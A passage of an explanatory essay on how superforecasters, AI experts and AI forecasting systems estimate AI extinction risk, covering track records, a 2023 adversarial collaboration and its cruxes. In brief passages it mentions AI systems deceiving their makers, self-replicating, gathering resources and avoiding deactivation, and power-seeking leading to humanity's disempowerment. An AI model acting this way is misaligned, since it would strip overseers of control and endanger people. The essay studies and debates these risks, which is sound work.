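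Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when results are unlikely to embarrass them soon. This explanation attributes extreme long-range forecasts to a lack of discipline. But someone could sincerely believe that AI will look harmless until it becomes more capable than people and will then be dangerous. That person would also make ordinary forecasts for 2025 and extreme ones for the long run.

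More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.1 to 1, because both groups expected that outcome. Superforecasters would therefore need to be right about many such questions to make up for one bad miss.

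### The record in 2025 and 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), on which Mayland sits, gives faster feedback. The institute surveys the panel's experts, superforecasters and members of the public in regular waves, so it can see how they respond to events.

At first they repeated the tournament's mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, a new OpenAI model scored 33%. One reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five where each of the best earlier systems had solved one. Those systems had solved three different problems between them, which makes the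 advance look smaller, but the panel had still expected a score of 33% to take five years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth wave, in which participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Electricity is an example of level 8, agriculture of level 9, and the rise of humans of level 10. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which roughly halved the gap between the groups.

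On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. The median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The panel also forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, as measured by the organisation METR. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028 and the median expert by 2030.

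These revisions count against the idea that superforecasters give the same answer about every technology regardless of the facts. They changed their minds when AI improved, and by more than the experts did. They even gave an 8.5% chance that AI will matter as much as the rise of humans by 2040. That forecast is about AI's importance, not its danger, and the survey didn't cover whether they had also raised their estimates of extinction. But it suggests that people can take something like Larsen's species comparison seriously without sharing his fears.

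The revised forecasts may still have been too low. For the end of 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete 3.5-hour tasks with 80% success, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Revising forecasts after each surprise is better than not revising them, but it doesn't help much with a danger that might come only once.

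The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In his view, a good rule would have been to expect anything the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months. Todd isn't a neutral judge, because he had argued publicly for fast progress and is on the LEAP panel himself, but he also reports his own errors. For example, he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026.

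Todd also gives the kind of revenue forecast that Larsen had looked for. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. The forecast was too low, but roughly the right size. Most forecasters also correctly expected that AI would have had little effect on total employment or economic output by now.

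The rule that trends continue is harder to apply than it sounds, because a forecaster has to choose which trend to extrapolate, much as one who uses base rates has to choose a reference class. Todd describes this problem in his account of his own mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the new trend would last or the old one would return. He often forecast something halfway between, but the faster trend continued.

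Todd also found that *AI 2027*, the scenario Larsen helped to write, was among the most accurate forecasts. The AI Futures Project has graded it and estimates that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as it predicted. The scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. It overestimated how much the public would care about AI, which the group considers its biggest miss. It also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by the middle of 2026, and the group sees no sign that this has happened.

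The group chose the measures and graded its own forecasts, so the exact percentages call for some caution. But most of the figures are public, and they show that Larsen's side has recently predicted the speed of AI progress better than the superforecasters have. The record does not yet cover the scenario's later chapters, in which AI systems deceive their makers and people lose control.

A good record over one period is also weaker evidence of skill than it looks. If a hundred people know nothing about AI, and half always predict fast progress while the other half always predict slow progress, the first fifty will look like experts after two fast years. Company leaders may be in the same position as those fifty, because they have commercial reasons to promise a lot. The best way to tell skill from habit is to look for people who also correctly predicted where progress would be slow. *AI 2027*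 offers some evidence of skill, because it made detailed predictions on many subjects and its errors were not all in the same direction.

Astral Codex Ten describes a similar dispute among forecasting specialists. Some see the misses since 2022 as one big correlated failure, because AI capabilities rise together. On this view, good forecasters are sometimes wrong, and their usual methods may do well again later. Others suspect that those methods fail on AI. Superforecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it slightly. That normally beats reasoning from one big idea, but the more accurate AI forecasts have come from people with one such idea, that larger systems trained with more computing power keep getting better. The revisions of 2026 don't settle the dispute, because forecasters would catch up after the event under either explanation.

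### Forecasts made by AI

Since 2026, people have been able to consult AI systems that do about as well as the best human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters on the institute's test. On questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which often concern one-off events, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median. The institute last collected superforecasts for the test in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable with time.

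Live contests show similar results. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that AI systems finished first, second and fifth in September in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be luck. A year earlier they had led by 20 points. Wilson also pooled the forecasts of all 274 systems, and that larger team lost to the professionals by 12 points a question. Pooling doesn't help if it adds many forecasters who are much worse than the ones you already have.

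These results changed some sceptics' minds. A year before publishing *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville wrote that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks it is close, partly because of its success on open mathematical problems. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has a stake in this, but the contest scores support his view.

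AI forecasters belong to neither camp in the dispute between Larsen and the superforecasters, and they can answer thousands of separate questions quickly. But they learned from text that includes what both camps have written, so their errors are unlikely to be independent of either camp's, which limits their use as a third judge. According to Astral Codex Ten, they have underestimated AI progress along with the human superforecasters, and they gave a low probability to a Millennium Prize solution shortly before one arrived. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute said that telling an AI to adopt the AI Futures Project's outlook doesn't help, because the AI raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what that outlook would imply for each.

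It is also unclear whether their skill carries over to unusual questions. About a year ago, the institute found that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won the next election. Questions about causes are even harder. A bad economy may help the opposition win and then continue after the election, so a forecaster can correctly expect a bad economy after an opposition win even if the new government does no harm. Researchers can't rerun an election to check what caused the outcome, so the institute is testing AI systems on Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

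Long-range forecasts are the hardest to test. The Metaculus Cup covers only four months, and competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to have a record over years. Developers can instead test them on past events, using only information from before a certain date. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which reviews the evidence up to May, warns that such tests often go wrong because later information leaks in. Telling a model to ignore that information doesn't solve the problem. In one study the review describes, models told to act as if they had no information about the outcomes still scored very differently from models that actually had none.

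A forecast of human extinction from AI combines most of these difficulties. It concerns events decades away, depends on the pace of AI progress, and is usually conditional on something like the arrival of AGI. AI forecasters, like superforecasters, have earned deference through their results on short-run questions about the news. Anyone who cites either on extinction has to assume that skill on those questions carries over to a different kind of question.

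## What happens when the two sides exchange arguments

Track records can't yet show who is right about extinction, so the two sides can only try to persuade each other with arguments. Larsen thinks superforecasters give low estimates partly because they know little about AI. If that is the main reason, their estimates should rise after they hear the case for AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice.

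### Persuasion in the 2022 tournament

The institute gave participants in the 2022 tournament months to exchange arguments and rewarded them for arguments that persuaded others. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither the superforecasters nor the experts persuaded the other group much. In May 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute asked a few of the forecasters whether they wanted to change their answers, and most didn't.

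Persuasion had little chance to work in the tournament, though. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, complained that participants had to spread their arguments over dozens of questions. He wanted to focus on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Another participant noticed that team discussion declined over the months.

McCluskey met many superforecasters who suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, like the hype before earlier disappointments. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed, but he partly blames himself. He had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people held this view, and he wasn't ready to argue against it. Some of the weak replies he heard may therefore have come from people who had never heard a good case against their view.

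### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller, more intensive study, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The institute chose 11 "sceptics" from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. It found the 11 "concerned" participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, and a wider search among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

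For eight weeks, the two sides argued on an online forum and held one-on-one video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Everyone forecast the probability that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

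| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| People who raised their forecast | 5 | 0 |
| People who lowered it | 4 | 6 |

(One more sceptic raised a forecast only to correct a typing error.) The medians came about five percentage points closer, almost entirely because the concerned side moved. The sceptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46% because the two most worried sceptics became less worried. By Bayes' rule, the median sceptic moved as if eight weeks of argument had a combined likelihood ratio of 1.2. Reaching the concerned group's 20% would have required a ratio of about 250.

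Even those five points were not all due to the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously that spring. One of those three went from 60% to 30%.

A few sceptics did defer a little. One doubled a forecast because most other people's forecasts were higher, citing the wisdom of crowds, and two more raised theirs after learning how worried particular people were. Another thought there was a 50% chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, and so multiplied it by ten straight away. This is good reasoning, because people who expect, on balance, to raise an estimate later should raise it now.

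At the end, the institute asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants knew that sceptics think that it is hard to kill everyone, that many things would have to go wrong in turn, and that the case for danger rests on theory. The sceptics knew that the concerned participants were impressed by the speed of progress and thought nobody had worked out how to give AI acceptable goals. They could also explain instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all find it useful to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

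Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against mutual ignorance "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer, since people can list an argument without having thought it through, and some participants felt that the other side had misunderstood them.

### Looking for questions that would settle it

The group also looked for cruxes, short-term questions whose answers should change people's estimates of the long-term risk. The group and the institute came up with about 250, and participants forecast 37 of them. All but one of the 37 were due to resolve by about 2030.

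The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the outside world. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael:

| | Blake's forecast | Yael's forecast | Gap |
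|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. With a compromise of 22%, the gap they should expect afterwards is:

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

The best crux therefore removes about one point, or 5% of the disagreement. Most of that comes from the chance that testers find nothing and Yael becomes a little less worried.

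A crux like this can narrow the expected gap between two people only if they disagree about how likely it is. If Blake and Yael had agreed on how likely the finding was, the expected gap would have stayed at 22.7 points, because consistent forecasters can't expect their own estimates to rise or fall on average. The small effect suggests the dispute isn't mainly about what will happen by 2030.

The conditional forecasts are also unstable. One question asked about two AI disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if this happened. When the institute asked again and allowed an hour, the answer was 17%.

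At least one of the 37 events has already happened. It was that by 2030 an AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, a Millennium Prize Problem or one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and Alpöge found a proof of it with Claude in November 2026. Understanding AI reported that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day. A panel of experts has the final say, but the proof fits the description. The median sceptic gave the event a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, so this outcome favours the sceptics by two to one. But neither side expected it to matter much. The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't, and the concerned group's was 20% and about 24%.

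Another question was whether an AI would forecast better than a team of ten superforecasters in 2030. The concerned group put the probability at 33% and the sceptics at 19%. AI systems have already roughly caught up, so the answer is likely to be yes.

The deadline for the METR question is the end of 2030, and people may still argue about the answer. One reader of the study pointed out that "avoiding deactivation" could mean starting spare copies, which is fairly easy, or breaking into secure computing centres, which is much harder. A sceptic thought models might pass the test "only barely".

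### Where the sides agree

The two groups were much closer on some related questions:

| Outcome caused by AI | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| Over 60% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| Any of a wider set of bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 |
| Any of the same set within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

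The wider set also includes the loss of half the world's population and a collapse in human well-being. So the sceptics weren't generally optimistic about AI. One of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work.

The two sides disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind, and that societies might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems. But the 405-year difference is hard to interpret. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the question would count a future in which people follow the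 advice of AIs that serve them well.

### Base rates and starting assumptions

Participants named the difference in base rates that Larsen emphasises. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group tended to start from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether it was more extraordinary for AI to kill everyone or for humanity to survive alongside something smarter.

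A concerned participant called Teshi described another difference in starting point. Sceptics list the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried people list the things that must all go right for it to survive. If each list has five things, each with a 50% chance, the probability of extinction is 3% on the sceptics' list and 97% on the other. Both sides may multiply correctly, but each assumes a default outcome that the other rejects.

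One participant lowered a forecast from 22.9% to 17.5% because of evidence about a base rate. This person had relied on what happened to other human species after modern humans appeared, and found the record less bleak than expected. This supports Larsen's idea that arguing about base rates can be productive, although the evidence made a worried person less worried.

Not everyone on the concerned side shares that idea. A participant called Wesley thought that reference classes were less useful here than in most forecasts, so he relied on object-level arguments. The sceptics distrusted such arguments when they had many steps and nobody had tested them. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that this difference goes beyond AI, but they only studied arguments about AI.

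### Do the sceptics know the arguments?

The former Metaculus employee in the LessWrong thread said that the professional forecasters he asked hardly knew the case for AI risk, and McCluskey's account of the tournament partly supports him. But the sceptics of 2023 did engage with the subject. They spent a median of 80 hours on it, the most that the institute would pay for, and some went on working unpaid. The concerned participants spent a median of 31 hours. Part of the difference is due to reading that the institute assigned to the sceptics, much of which the concerned participants presumably knew already.

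Other superforecasters have studied the case in writing. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment for superforecasters to review a report by Joe Carlsmith, one of its analysts, on AI systems that seek power. Carlsmith describes the project in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The survey divided his argument into six premises about what would happen by 2070:

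- People will be able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically.
- They will have strong incentives to do so.
- Safe versions will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use.
- Some systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion.
- This will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
- That loss will amount to an existential catastrophe.

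Reviewers estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true. They could still have read the report carelessly, but they had to consider each step of the argument. A critic can see from the published reviews which premise a reviewer doubts and dispute that doubt, instead of guessing it from one low overall probability.

These reviewers and the 11 sceptics are a small group who were paid to study the question. The Metaculus employee was talking about forecasters in general, so he may well be right about most of them. That would justify giving less weight to superforecasters who haven't studied AI risk. But it wouldn't show that studying it would change their minds, and the 2023 study suggests that many wouldn't change them.

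It is hard to blame poor advocates, given how the institute recruited the concerned group. McCluskey had noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the tournament's experts, but in 2023 people who took AI risk seriously recommended participants who could present the case clearly. The group's 20% therefore isn't the view of AI experts in general, because its members came largely from one intellectual community and may share that community's mistakes.

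### Scott Alexander's compromise

The blogger Scott Alexander faced Larsen's problem when the tournament results came out in July 2023. He had put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, far above either group's median. He considered several excuses for ignoring the results and found most of them weak. The organisers had designed the incentives carefully, and the participants had given sensible answers where past data existed. Events since 2022 might justify raising the superforecasters' estimate of an AI catastrophe from about 2% to 5%, still far from his own view of the danger.

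Alexander also worried about hypocrisy. He wants people who think the moon landing was faked to trust the experts over their own reasoning, and it seemed unfair to exempt himself. But the superforecasters' arguments, as McCluskey reported them, sounded to him like the same bad ones he had heard many times before. He also suspected that many participants were new to the subject and couldn't absorb it in a couple of months while working on dozens of other questions. The institute had already finished the study that tested this explanation but didn't publish the results until the following year.

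He eventually lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%. That is like taking an ordinary average in which the median superforecaster gets between a quarter and two fifths of the weight. He found the superforecasters' arguments about as poor as Larsen did, but their opinion still moved him a long way.

Alexander joked that he was only following the example of the experts and superforecasters, who had refused to defer to each other. Their refusal isn't evidence that refusing to defer works, because at least one of the groups must be badly wrong about the risk and would have done better to change its forecast.

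### What the lack of movement can mean

People with different priors can agree about every argument and still assign very different probabilities to the conclusion. Suppose two people accept that a new argument has a likelihood ratio of 5. One person's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the other's rises from 25% to 62.5%. Their odds still differ by the same factor, but the gap in percentage points has more than doubled.

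The sceptics would have kept the same forecasts whether the case for AI risk was weak and they judged it correctly, or it was strong and they judged it badly. To tell which happened, someone has to assess the arguments, which is what the two sides disagreed about in the first place.

The 2023 study does show that priors aren't the whole explanation. Participants were asked how their estimate of the risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten said it would rise, eight that it would fall and four that it would stay the same, and each camp included both people who said it would rise and people who said it would fall. One concerned participant thought such growth would mean that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, while another thought it would mean that people had learned to control it. These two disagree about what the evidence means, so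 more evidence of this kind could move their estimates further apart.

Each side in the study also judged the other by its own standards. Among the questions due by 2030, the one that mattered most to the median sceptic was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the concerned group, it was whether well-known alignment researchers, who work on giving AI acceptable goals, would become less worried. If three of five named researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change theirs at all. One of these sceptics, called Gus, explained that "if they don't convince me now, I am not sure I should be updating". Gus takes the same step from "I wasn't persuaded" to "their opinion tells me nothing" that Birnbaum criticised in Larsen.

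The concerned group gave superforecasters' future opinions some weight, though much less than alignment researchers' opinions. But the study can't show whether either side was right to trust the other so little, because that depends on how reliable each group's long-run forecasts about AI are.

Academics who work with their opponents can often run studies together as well as argue. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2026) reports on 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. These figures may be too optimistic because the paper covers only scholars who finished their projects. Some of the scholars credited joint studies with showing when each side's theory held. The AI forecasters had no experiment to run together, and the closest substitute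 they found, the METR question, would remove only about a twentieth of their disagreement.
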